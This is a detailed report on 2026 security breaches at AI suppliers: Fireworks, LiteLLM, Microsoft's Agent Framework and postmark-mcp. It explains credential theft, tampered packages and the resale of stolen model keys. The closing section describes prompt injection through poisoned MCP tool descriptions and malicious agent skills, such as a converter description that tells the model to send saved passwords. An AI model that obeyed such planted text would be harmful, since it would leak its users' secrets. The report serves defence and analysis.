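Uber's notice to affected people, dated 10 November, did not name the supplier or list the stolen data, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). Uber later confirmed to the news site TechCrunch that the supplier was Fireworks.

The attacker took images of driving licences, which showed names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. The attacker used credentials stolen from Uber's supplier to enter a cloud storage account that Uber had created for the supplier's work, as CyberSec24 reported in *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's License Records* (2026).

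Fireworks told Uber about the theft on 9 October, and Uber cut its data connections with the company. David dated the attacker's access to 7 October, two days before Uber was told and one day after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials and began containing it. At least one stolen credential therefore still worked after the discovery. A warning on 6 October might have let Uber cancel it in time, although Fireworks may not yet have known which customers were at risk.

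Uber said its security systems raised no alert because the attacker used valid credentials, a problem Drift's customers had also faced. This is only a partial explanation, because security systems can still detect when valid credentials are used from an unusual place or to fetch an unusual amount of data. Accepting the credentials only from approved IP addresses, as Okta did, could have protected Uber, unless the requests came through Fireworks' own servers.

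Early reports greatly understated the number of victims. Stan counted 7,870 people from filings in Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island, and warned that the total would probably rise. A Texas filing on 13 November had already put the national total at 149,346, according to Lazzaroni (2026), in *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées*. Uber said it had found no misuse of the data and offered free credit monitoring, but drivers cannot change personal details such as their dates of birth.

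Uber had limited the damage, because the stolen credentials did not open its other systems, but the storage account alone held licence details for nearly 150,000 people. Stan found it unclear why an inference provider had such data. Many AI models can read text from photographs, so Uber may have used one to check licences or extract their details. If so, Uber could have reduced the loss by deleting each image once the model had processed it.

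### Notion's chat transcripts

Notion used Fireworks to run some of the open models in its product and to classify conversations for Insights, a feature that shows customers how their staff use Notion's AI assistant. The stolen transcripts came from the classification work. Notion (2026) said the breach affected fewer than 1% of its workspaces, the shared areas where customers keep their documents.

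Fireworks first told Notion on the evening of 2 November that attackers had accessed a small set of data. Notion examined the set and found only synthetic test data, but it disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted all its data there on 4 November. On 6 November Fireworks reported that the attackers might have accessed customer data. Fireworks confirmed the final dataset on 8 November, and Notion contacted the affected customers the next day.

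Notion disconnected quickly once it knew, but the first warning came 27 days after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials and nine days after the second intrusion. The data was deleted on 4 November, before anyone had told Notion that customer data was at risk, and the deletion could not remove copies that the attackers had already taken. Notion later analysed a dataset that Fireworks supplied. A customer in this position would benefit from recording what the supplier holds before deleting it, so that it can check the supplier's account of the loss.

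Notion described most of the transcripts as "unattributable" because they carried no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. They also left out the data that tools returned when the assistant used them. The conversations could still identify someone. A user who asked for help with a letter may have included a name and address, and one who asked about a failed login may have pasted in the password. Notion told affected customers to treat the text as exposed and replace any credentials they had typed into the assistant, and let them review the affected transcripts inside their workspaces.

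### Cursor's agent traces

The attack on Cursor went further, because the attacker used the stolen data to break into other systems. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, traced the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. The key opened a storage bucket, a kind of online folder, that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks.

The bucket held coding-agent traces, mostly from 2025. A trace is a record of an agent's work, which can include the user's request, the files the agent read and the commands it ran. The traces came from sessions where Cursor's Privacy Mode was off, and Cursor had permission to use them for training models. Cursor said the attacker obtained traces from fewer than 0.05% of users with Privacy Mode off. A small number of the traces still contained credentials, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials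 exposed this way.

Starting with those few credentials, the attacker got into online tools that Cursor used, then reached archived source code, customer-support emails and summaries of some agent conversations. Cursor has not explained how credentials from the traces gave access to its own tools. Its engineers probably use their own product, so some of the recorded sessions may have been theirs.

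As in the Drift campaign, the support records were useful to the attacker because they included credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team.

Cursor had made the bucket read-only, so the key did not let the attacker alter or delete the traces. This follows the principle of least privilege, but it could not limit how the attacker used credentials found in the traces. The access a key gives depends on the contents of the files it opens as well as on its permissions.

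Cursor's monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company disabled the key and began replacing credentials. Its account describes this response before the attacker's next move but doesn't date it. If the account is in chronological order, the attacker still had a working credential after Cursor began responding, much as at Fireworks on 7 October.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

On 29 October, the attacker used a credential stolen from Cursor's internal systems to distribute malware to developers. The attacker targeted an extension that lets developers use Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, inside their editor.

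Cursor's extension marketplace draws on Open VSX, a public registry, and caches copies of extensions to deliver them quickly. The attacker put altered copies of the extension into that cache. The version at Open VSX remained clean, so a developer who inspected it there would have seen nothing wrong. Cursor's marketplace served the malicious version from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, a little over 11 hours.

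This was a tampered update like the one SolarWinds' customers received in 2020, except that the attacker did not need to enter the software maker's systems. Anthropic did not publish the altered copies, and Cursor said the attack did not exploit a flaw in Anthropic's product. Cursor's own application was not affected because the company ships it from a separate code-hosting system that the attacker did not reach.

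According to Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October, the altered extension was mainly meant to give the attacker lasting access to the developer's computer through SSH, a standard method of remote login. It added the attacker's key to the computer's list of accepted keys, tried to switch on the SSH service, and tried to open a connection to the attacker's server through which the attacker could log in. Background scripts would retry the connection about once a minute. The extension also sent the attacker details of the computer, including the username, working folders, and the names, but not the values, of environment variables.

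The remote login mostly failed because switching on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which the extension did not have on most Mac and Windows computers, and because the malicious code contained errors. Cursor got the hosting company to take the attacker's server offline, which cut off any remaining connections.

Even without special rights, the extension added the attacker's key, installed its background scripts and sent out the computer's details. Removing the extension left the key and scripts behind, so Cursor supplied a separate clean-up program. Cursor also told users to replace any credentials accessible from an affected machine. Developers who had already turned on SSH may have faced a greater risk, because their computers would already have been ready to accept the attacker's key.

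Cursor's description of the affected releases changed over the next two weeks:

| | Notice of 29 October | Update of 13 November |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious releases | 2.1.313 only | 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 |
| Users | At most 5,000 "were affected" | At most 5,000 potentially received a malicious copy |

The later wording makes clear that 5,000 is an upper limit on downloads, not a count of compromised computers. The added release matters more in practice because Cursor had first said it had no evidence of tampering with other versions, so a developer with release 2.1.312 could reasonably have concluded that they were safe. Cursor's test looked for the attacker's SSH key rather than a version number, so it would probably have caught both releases if they installed the same key. But the developer would have had to think to run it.

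### One intrusion or several

Uber, Notion and Cursor each traced their losses to Fireworks, but David noted that no public statement confirms that one intrusion caused all three. The published dates link only Uber's loss to a particular intrusion, because the attacker read Uber's data 17 days before the second intrusion.

| Customer | When the attacker reached its data | When Fireworks warned it |
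|---|---|---|
| Uber | 7 October | 9 October |
| Notion | No date given | 2 November, then 6 November about customer data |
| Cursor | No date given | No date given |

Cursor's key could have been among the secrets in the evaluation jobs, which the intruder had reached by 6 October. It could also have been on one of the development machines that an intruder reached on 24 October, five days before the tampered extension appeared. Fireworks deserves more blame if the key was exposed by 6 October, because it then had more than three weeks, rather than five days, to find the key and have Cursor cancel it. There may also have been more than one attacker, since people who steal credentials often sell them.

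### The limits of a no-retention promise

Companies that send confidential text to an AI provider often ask for zero data retention, a promise that the provider will not keep prompts or answers after processing them. They ask for it because an intruder cannot steal text that the provider no longer has. Notion did not say in its 12 November advisory what Fireworks had agreed to on retention, but Fireworks' systems held Notion's transcripts long enough for attackers to reach them, and Notion still had data there to delete on 4 November.

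A provider may break such a promise, perhaps by mistake. For example, an engineer may turn on detailed logging to investigate a fault and forget to turn it off. The customer is unlikely to notice, because the copies are on the provider's machines.

A provider can also keep its promise and still protect little of a customer's data, because the promise may cover only live requests to a model. Customers may separately upload datasets for training, evaluation or classification, which the provider has to store for at least as long as the job takes. At Fireworks, the attackers took stored datasets, evaluation secrets and old traces. The company reported no impact on its inference product, and Cursor said the attackers had not reached its active requests. A promise about live requests, even if kept, would not have protected the traces in Cursor's bucket, because Cursor had put them there itself.

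David argued that customers most need to know what data a supplier holds and which other systems its credentials can open, and that neither zero retention nor a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses the supplier's security controls, provides this information. For Notion, the data included the Insights transcripts as well as the live requests. For Uber and Cursor, the systems that Fireworks' credentials could open included storage the two companies ran themselves.

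### How AI records collect secrets

The attackers at Fireworks used stolen credentials and a weakness at a supplier's supplier, both familiar methods. None of the companies reported that anyone had manipulated a model. The records the attackers found are more typical of AI suppliers, because prompts, agent traces and evaluation jobs tend to accumulate secrets that their owners never meant to share.

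Users at least choose the text of their prompts, though someone who pastes an error message into a chatbot may overlook a password in it. A company can warn employees about this, but some will forget.

An agent can collect a secret without anyone pasting it into the conversation. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why an application cannot connect to its database. The agent opens the configuration file, which contains the database password, and its contents become part of the model's input. If the software saves a full trace, it saves the password too. The developer may not know that the agent read it.

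Evaluation jobs need credentials to reach data and other models. This is dangerous when a team treats a test as unimportant but gives it the same key as its live product. Suppliers that monitor AI applications can hold similar keys. Paganini (2026) reports in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* that in May 2026 attackers entered an AWS account at Braintrust, a startup in that business, and may have obtained the secrets its customers used to connect to AI models. Braintrust told its customers to replace their keys.

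Older software has the same weakness to some extent. Programs have long written passwords into error logs by accident, and Vercel's customers stored readable keys without using any AI. Agents make the problem worse because they read so much during a task. AI companies also have a reason to keep records of real work, which are useful for training and testing models. An ordinary error log loses most of its value within weeks, but most of Cursor's traces were at least nine months old when the attack became public.

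Companies can try to remove secrets before they store or share such records. Redaction software usually searches for recognisable patterns, such as the letters that begin an AWS key. It works less well on ordinary passwords, which can look like any other word. It also has to be extremely accurate. If a collection of traces contained 100,000 credentials and the software removed 99.9% of them, 100 would remain, and an attacker might need only one.

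Cursor responded by scanning its code repositories and other internal data for secrets. It also expanded network restrictions so that stolen credentials would not work outside their intended location. These restrictions help even when redaction misses a credential. Short-lived credentials also help, because they may have expired by the time anyone steals the trace.

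## LiteLLM and the theft of model keys

Fireworks blamed its October breaches on a group that resells stolen access to AI models. Many organisations keep their keys to those models in an AI gateway, and LiteLLM is a widely used open-source one. In 2026 attackers twice published tampered versions of LiteLLM, and researchers also found hundreds of LiteLLM gateways with little or no protection. These failures had different causes and put different people at risk.

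### What an AI gateway holds

A company that buys models from several providers can send its applications' requests through a gateway instead of giving each application a key for each provider. Each application then needs only a key to the gateway, which adds the provider's key and forwards the request. Administrators can replace a provider key in one place and set a budget for each team. Unit 42, whose parent company sells a gateway, recommends gateways as a defence against key theft.

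But one break-in can expose all of these keys. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026), a LiteLLM gateway can also access every prompt and reply and connect to internal tools through MCP. It usually runs with a non-human cloud identity that lets it use other parts of the company's cloud account. An attacker who controls the gateway may therefore reach stored files or databases as well as the models.

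Gateways can also leak keys by accident. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported that some of its logs could include API keys in plain text. This happened when a company's own guardrail, a filter that checks requests, returned the whole request to the gateway, which then logged it. Anyone allowed to read those logs could have copied the keys.

### The tampered releases of March 2026

On 24 March attackers published two altered versions of the LiteLLM package, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* said the attackers appeared to have bypassed the package's release process and uploaded the files directly. LiteLLM believed the attack started with Trivy, a security scanner it ran while building its software. Attackers had already compromised Trivy and used it to steal credentials.

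The altered versions searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. People who installed the package that day without specifying a version were at risk. Some of them may never have chosen LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it automatically. Users of LiteLLM's hosted service were safe, as were companies that ran the official container image, a ready-made copy of the gateway with fixed versions of its components.

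LiteLLM said the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gave 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and counted more than 119,000 downloads. The longer period fits the download count better, because at the usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, 40 minutes would produce only about 68,000 installs of all LiteLLM versions combined. A company checking its records should use the longer period, and LiteLLM advised checking any installation made before 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload.

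Download counts do not show how many organisations lost data, since one automated system may install the same package many times a day. Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed that it was a victim and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected, as Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). SANS (2026), a security-training organisation, described Mercor as the first to officially acknowledge that the campaign had breached it.

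The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. Researchers attributed the LiteLLM attack to a different group, TeamPCP, which was thought to have begun working with Lapsus$. A credential stolen by the package could have given Lapsus$ access to Mercor's systems, but Nolan found it unclear how the group had got the data.

### Gateways that accepted the example key

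A LiteLLM gateway has a master key, which gives its holder administrator control. The setup guide uses "sk-1234" as an example and tells operators to replace it with a long random value. In February 2026 the security company Wiz tested 3,074 publicly accessible gateways, and 294 accepted the example key. Wiz published the result in September.

In 191 of the 294 cases, the operator had set no master key, so the gateway would have accepted anything. In the other 103, the operator had left the example key in place. Getting into these gateways did not require stealing a credential or tampering with a package.

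LiteLLM's security policy excludes setup mistakes of this kind, and the operators were clearly at fault. But in older versions of LiteLLM, a gateway started without a master key treated every visitor as an administrator, which made the mistake more dangerous. Vercel's customers had a similar problem with environment variables, which stayed readable unless a developer changed a setting.

The count of 294 gateways comes from direct observation, but it is old. Wiz scanned again in August and found more than 85,000 apparent gateways. It thought most were test systems or decoys set up to attract attackers, so the two counts don't show whether the problem grew.

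Wiz also showed in its own tests that an administrator could make the gateway reveal the credentials of its cloud identity. The administrator creates a route that forwards requests to the internal address where the cloud provider supplies credentials to its servers, and the gateway returns the response. The Hacker News found no report of anyone doing this to a real company. The evidence that attackers look for gateways is better. According to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026), Wiz's decoy servers recorded real attacks, including credential theft. Wiz sells cloud security, so it benefits when companies worry about these weaknesses.

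### The unrevoked key of October 2026

The October attack began with a master key that belonged to LiteLLM, not to a customer. The key gave the attacker access to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental tool in which AI agents wrote code and proposed changes on GitHub. The attacker then hijacked LiteLLM's release pipeline, the automated system that builds and publishes its software. The following times come from Wang (2026), *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, and The Hacker News (2026), *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release Pipeline*.

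| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM accidentally publishes the key on GitHub; it soon overwrites the file but does not revoke the key |
| 10 October | The attacker uses the key to enter the Agent Platform and copies a GitHub token, then uses that token to get two engineers' tokens |
| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker redirects the release pipeline to a lookalike code repository |
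| 21 October, 11:40 | The pipeline publishes the malicious version, 1.107.0, on PyPI; container images follow six minutes later |
| 21 October, 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| 21 October, 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 21 October, 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the container images |

LiteLLM's staff had noticed the leak in May and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. It still worked 136 days later. Overwriting the file gave little protection, because anyone who had already seen it could have kept a copy.

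The GitHub token made the mistake much more damaging. The agents needed permission to propose code changes, but LiteLLM had given the platform an unrestricted token from its GitHub organisation owner's account. Under least privilege, the platform would have had its own service account with access to a few repositories. A thief with that account's token could still have proposed bad code, but could not have taken over the release pipeline with the token alone.

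LiteLLM normally required a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. Earlier that week, it had relaxed this rule to release fixes more often, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used a different engineer's stolen token for each step. Wang pointed out that the owner's token would also have let the attacker remove the rule, so keeping the rule might only have made the attack easier to notice.

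The safeguards adopted after March did not stop this attack. LiteLLM had switched to Trusted Publishers, a PyPI system that replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones. That makes it harder to upload a package from outside the pipeline, as the March attackers did. But in October LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version. The official container images, which had been safe in March, also contained it, but LiteLLM's private release for enterprise customers did not.

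Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* reports that the malicious version collected the provider keys stored in LiteLLM. The attacker had also searched LiteLLM's internal systems, mainly for AI model keys, which are now easy to sell.

### How criminals sell access to models

LLMjacking is the use or resale of stolen access to AI models. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, traces it to May 2024 and reports that it has since grown into an organised criminal market. LLMjacking resembles cryptojacking, in which attackers mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, but a stolen model key can run up a large bill much faster because providers usually keep answering requests and charge for them later.

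Thieves find keys in public code, steal them with malware or phishing, and collect them through tampered packages. *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Google found attackers most often got in with exposed or stolen cloud identity tokens. A thief who controls a developer's whole account can also create new keys, remove billing limits and turn off alerts.

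The thieves then test which keys work and sell the access. Unit 42 described websites called transfer stations, many of which advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. A customer buys credits and sends prompts to the station, which forwards them to the model provider using one of its stolen keys. The station can switch to another key when one stops working, and the customer never sees the keys.

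Many customers of transfer stations are developers who want cheaper access to a model or live where its maker does not offer it. Unit 42 also suspects that rival states use the stations for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model. A station can give customers a weaker model than they paid for and search their prompts for secrets.

Victims can lose a lot of money before they notice. In one of Unit 42's cases, attackers added exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes and ran up charges of nearly $1 million. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that some victims had fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and that the total at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone cut off the attacker.

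Google's investigators saw these charges in their own cases. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, traced them to several cloud and model providers. The figures do not show what a typical theft costs. Companies are more likely to hire investigators after a large loss, and Google sells investigations and security software.

### The wave of October 2026

LiteLLM's October attack came during a series of breaches at companies that host code, models or agents for developers. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), Wiz counted at least nine such platforms that disclosed incidents that month, including Fireworks, Railway, Warp and OpenCode. It added three more by 3 November. One of the nine, Zeabur, announced it would close because of its breach.

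OpenCode makes a coding agent and runs Console, a service much like a gateway. A team saves its provider keys in Console, and its members can then use the models without seeing the keys. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports that an intruder got into an old system on the night of 16 October, while OpenCode was retiring it. OpenCode told 1.4% of Console's users to revoke their keys.

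Some users soon reported charges for requests they had not made. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) collected several of these reports, with losses from about €200 to $1,700. OpenCode said only that the keys "may have been exposed". It connected the breach to a large distillation attack but did not explain how.

According to the platforms' public reports, intruders looked for stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models. Read and McCarthy argued that this pattern fit with faster attacks by AI agents and the growing resale market. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp had each reported signs of a "swarm" of agents, although most of the affected companies had published few technical details.

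Nobody has shown that one group carried out all the attacks. Wiz found no single flaw or supplier that linked them, and the companies gave different causes, from stolen credentials to a weakness in a build system. Several groups could have chosen the same kind of target independently, because each knew it could sell the keys.

### One key, from first test to bulk use

Wiz followed two stolen keys in detail. They belonged to companies that had given them to one of the breached platforms, and they worked with Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from many developers. Wiz did not name the platform or the companies.

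Someone tested both keys within 30 minutes of the reported theft. Each test was a single request from a home internet address, part of a one-minute sweep through keys from several organisations. The sender first requested Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, and then Claude Opus 5.5, which worked. Over the following days, each key received between 14 and 120 requests a day, few enough to go unnoticed in a large company's normal traffic.

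After four days, the attacker used one of the keys to try one request on each of many models, then checked how much use the account allowed. Bulk requests began 22 seconds later. Over the next thirty hours, the attacker made about 800,000 calls, about 90% of which succeeded, before someone disabled the key.

The key's permissions let the attacker spread the calls across many regions, the separate groups of data centres where Amazon runs Bedrock. Each region limits how quickly an account can make requests. Spreading the calls avoided most of these limits, so Bedrock slowed or refused only about 6% of the calls.

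Wiz observed the calls and their timing but inferred where the keys came from. That inference is fairly strong, because the breached platform had been the keys' main legitimate user and the first test closely followed the theft. Wiz also inferred from the small, regular requests that a single program was checking whether the keys still worked. The four-day gap would fit a sale from a thief to a reseller, but the calls alone cannot show that the key changed hands.

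Short-lived credentials would have limited this theft. A key that lasted an hour might have worked when it was first tested, but it would have expired long before the bulk use began. Customers could also have restricted their keys to the platform's usual internet addresses, the measure that protected Okta from the Drift attackers.

### How a spending cap and a regional limit reduce the loss

A spending cap stops a key or an account from running up more than a fixed bill. The following example shows the effect on a theft like the one Wiz traced. It assumes that:

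- the attacker makes 24,000 successful calls an hour, the average in Wiz's case
- each successful call costs 5 cents
- the bulk use starts at noon and could continue for thirty hours, until 6 p.m. the next day
- the cap is $2,000 a day, takes effect immediately and resets at midnight
- the regional limit confines the key to one region, which allows 6,000 calls an hour
- the company makes no calls of its own.

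Without any controls, the attacker spends $1,200 an hour. The regional limit reduces this to $300.

| Controls on the key | Loss if staff disable it after 6 hours | Loss after 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7,200 | $36,000 |
| Regional limit | $1,800 | $9,000 |
| Spending cap | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Both | $1,800 | $4,000 |

The cap saves more in a long attack because it sets a maximum daily loss. The regional limit slows the spending, which gives staff more time to respond. An attacker would reach a $500 alert in 25 minutes without the regional limit and in 1 hour and 40 minutes with it. An alert is much weaker without a cap, because the spending continues until somebody reads the message and disables the key.

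The result depends heavily on the price of a call. If each call cost 17 cents, perhaps because the attacker sent long documents or large amounts of code, the same traffic would cost about $98,000 a day, close to the daily losses in Google's worst cases. The $2,000 cap would still limit the thirty-hour loss to $4,000.

A cap can also interrupt the company's own work. Once the attacker has used up the day's allowance, the provider refuses legitimate requests too, so a customer-service assistant might stop working until midnight. A regional limit can have a similar effect if the attacker's calls fill the region's quota. Giving each application its own key and cap would confine the interruption to one application.

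The company also has to set the cap with the provider, because a budget in the gateway covers only requests that pass through the gateway. A thief who has copied the provider's key can call the provider directly. OpenCode's users, for example, could not limit the use of a stolen key with their Console budgets, and deleting the key from Console did not cancel it. They had to revoke it with the provider, where they could also set a spending limit on its replacement.

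Even a provider's spending cap won't stop a thief who can raise it. Unit 42 advised companies to review every account that can change spending limits. An application must be able to call a model, but it doesn't need to be able to change its own spending limit.

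## Tampered packages and plugins: Microsoft's Agent Framework and postmark-mcp

The tampered LiteLLM releases harmed developers who had installed a trusted package and let it update automatically. Attackers exploited the same habit through two other AI components. In November 2026 they published malicious versions of Agent Framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents. In September 2025 the developer of postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let AI assistants send email, changed it to send him a copy of every message.

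Both attacks worked by running ordinary code. Attackers can also use the text in MCP servers and agent skills (written instructions that teach an agent a task), because the model reads that text as guidance.

### Two Agent Framework releases in 33 minutes

Python developers can install Agent Framework through agent-framework, a small package that mainly brings in the toolkit's other packages. Taylor (2026) confirmed in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* that someone had uploaded two versions of the package to PyPI without authorisation on 17 November. Version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC and version 1.26.2 followed 33 minutes later.

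Both versions were gone within an hour. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* put the end of the exposure at about 21:20, and Read's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (2026) put it at about 21:30. According to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026), version 1.26.1 had already disappeared when the attacker uploaded 1.26.2, so removing the bad release had not stopped the attacker from publishing another.

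Version 1.26.1 started the malware in the background by adding a .pth file to the folder that holds installed Python packages. Python reads every .pth file in that folder when it starts. These files normally tell Python where to look for other code, but Python also runs any line in them that begins with "import", and the added file contained one such line.

The malware therefore ran every time Python started in that environment, even for programs unrelated to Agent Framework. Pip, the standard tool for installing and removing Python packages, is itself a Python program. According to KBY Technologies, the security company JFrog found that uninstalling the package with pip would run the malware once more.

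Users had little reason to suspect the malicious versions, which still installed the genuine core of Agent Framework, so applications kept working. The malware's files also had names that suggested routine diagnostics. Version 1.26.2 used different file names from 1.26.1, so a company that searched only for the earlier names would have missed it.

The number of victims was probably small. Read said the package was usually downloaded about 41,000 times a week, or four times a minute. At that rate, people and automated systems would have downloaded it about 180 to 220 times while the malicious versions were available. The attacker collected the stolen data through a free account at webhook.site, a public service for inspecting web requests, and Wiz confirmed that the account had captured at most 50 requests. One machine could have sent several of these, because the malicious code could send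 a request each time Python started.

A single victim could still lose a lot. Automated build pipelines often install packages afresh for each job and hold credentials for the company's cloud accounts. Aikido considered these pipelines the most exposed because the malware ran with whatever access the job had.

### Why replacing stored secrets was not enough

The malware first copied credentials that were already on the machine. It took environment variables whose names contained words such as TOKEN, SECRET or OPENAI, and looked for similar values in up to 300 other running programs. It also opened as many as 60 files where developer tools save logins for Azure (Microsoft's cloud), code repositories and package registries. A company can make these credentials useless by replacing them.

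The malware also tried to get new credentials. A program running on Azure can have a managed identity, a non-human identity for which the platform issues short-lived tokens on request. Developers don't have to store a password for it, so none can leak. But the platform cannot easily identify which code on the machine is making the request, so malware can request a token in the same way as the legitimate program.

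According to Read, the malware requested managed-identity tokens for 12 resources, including file storage and Key Vault, where companies keep other secrets. Version 1.26.2 also targeted GitHub Actions, which runs build pipelines. Some of these pipelines can exchange a short-lived identity token for access to Azure, again without a stored secret.

In The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026), the security company SafeDep said that rotating stored secrets "does not cover" tokens issued by the platform. An existing token may keep working until it expires. If the malware is still installed, it can request another token the next time Python starts and copy the replacement secrets as well.

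A company therefore has to take the affected machine out of use and rebuild it from a clean copy before putting new credentials on it. Installing an older version of the package over the bad one is not enough. Taylor advised companies to rebuild affected machines, replace the credentials, and search their cloud and pipeline logs from 17 November onwards for activity they did not recognise. The logs may be the only way to find out what a thief did with a token that has since expired.

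It is unclear whether any of the requests for new tokens succeeded. KBY Technologies reported that StepSecurity, a company that protects build pipelines, had not confirmed any successful requests. JFrog found an error in the malware's request to Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service, that would have made the request fail. The malware could still have copied the pipeline's existing access token from an environment variable.

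### How the attacker got permission to publish

By 25 November, Microsoft had not explained how the attacker was able to publish under its name. Taylor said only that the malicious code was in the published packages and not in the project's source repository. Microsoft had taken the repository offline as a precaution and had no confirmed date for restoring it.

Read found no release labelled 1.26.1 in the repository. Microsoft normally publishes each version in two file formats, along with a matching version of the toolkit's core, but the attacker published 1.26.1 in only one format and without a new core. This suggests the attacker built the package elsewhere and uploaded it directly to PyPI, which someone could do with a stolen publishing token.

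The Register, a technology news site, suggested another explanation, that the attacker had got into an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation. KBY Technologies noted that nobody else had confirmed this. The two explanations are compatible, because an administrator's account might also have given the attacker a way to upload the package.

Microsoft had suffered a similar attack in May 2026. SANS reported that attackers published three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft Python package with about 417,000 downloads a month. They used a stolen publishing token. Wiz has not linked that attack to the one in November.

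### postmark-mcp: an email plugin that copied messages to its author

Postmark runs a service that companies use to send automated emails such as receipts and password resets. It wrote an MCP server so that AI assistants could send email through the service, and shared the code on GitHub. A developer with no connection to Postmark copied that code and published it on npm under the name postmark-mcp. In its security alert, Postmark said it had never published its MCP server on npm.

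The first 15 versions worked as intended. In version 1.0.16, the author added one line that put his own address in the BCC (blind copy) field of every email, where recipients could not see it. Koi, the security company that discovered the change, warned that the copied messages could include invoices, internal memos and password resets. A password-reset email is especially useful to a thief because its link may let him take over the account.

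Koi asked the author for an explanation. He did not reply, but he deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but copies already installed continued to send him their users' email.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the package's first upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the author published all the harmless versions within about two days and probably planned the theft from the start. Koi's account makes the package sound more established than it was, describing a tool that developers had come to rely on and suggesting that such a tool could be legitimate "for months" before turning malicious.

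The estimates of damage are also weak. Koi assumed that about 300 organisations were using the package and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. It described these figures as guesses. ThaiCERT counted 1,643 downloads across all versions, but almost every npm package gets some downloads from automated systems that copy or scan new packages. Neither source has identified an organisation whose emails were copied.

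### Why a check at installation missed it

A developer who read the code of version 1.0.15 would have found nothing wrong, because the harmful line was added later. People usually review a tool's code only once, when they want to add the tool. Many set up MCP servers with a command that fetches the newest version each time the server starts, so they may not notice that the code has changed.

The assistant could not detect the theft either. Suppose an employee asks it to email an invoice to a customer. The model passes the customer's address and the message text to the plugin, which adds its author's address, sends the email and replies that it has been sent. The model never receives the final list of recipients. If the assistant asks the employee to approve the email first, the employee sees only the customer's address and approves it.

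Narrower permissions would have helped less here than in the Drift breach, because an email plugin needs permission to send email, and the author misused that permission. A reviewer could have stopped the installation by checking whether Postmark had published the package.

### Attacks through a tool's description

The one added line in postmark-mcp would have worked just as well in an email library for an ordinary program. An MCP server also allows an attack that an ordinary library does not. When an assistant connects to the server, it receives each tool's name and a description of what the tool does and how to use it. The assistant adds these descriptions to the model's input so that the model can choose the right tool.

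An attacker can put other instructions in a tool's description. For example, a currency converter's description might include an instruction to look up the user's saved passwords first and include them in the conversion request. The converter's code could be harmless apart from storing what it receives, because the model retrieves and sends the passwords, using the access the user has given it through other tools. Security researchers call this form of prompt injection "tool poisoning".

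Agent skills offer an even more direct route, because users install them to have the agent follow their text. A skill is usually a folder with a text file of instructions, for example on how to prepare a company's monthly report, and sometimes scripts for the agent to run. A malicious instruction can look much like a legitimate one. For example, "Upload the finished report to this address" is a reasonable step unless the address belongs to someone outside the company who is trying to steal the report.

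These attacks differ in several practical ways from attacks through code:

| | Harmful code | Harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| What carries out the attack | The computer, as soon as the code runs | The model, if it follows the text |
| Access the attacker can use | Whatever the running program can reach | Whatever the agent's tools can reach |
| Reliability | Usually works the same way every time | Varies with the model and the task; the model may refuse |
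| How defenders look for it | Code scanners and tests | Reading the text, or having another model read it |

When an MCP server runs on its operator's machines, the operator can change a description at any time without publishing a new version. A customer who reviewed the server in January may be using different instructions in February.

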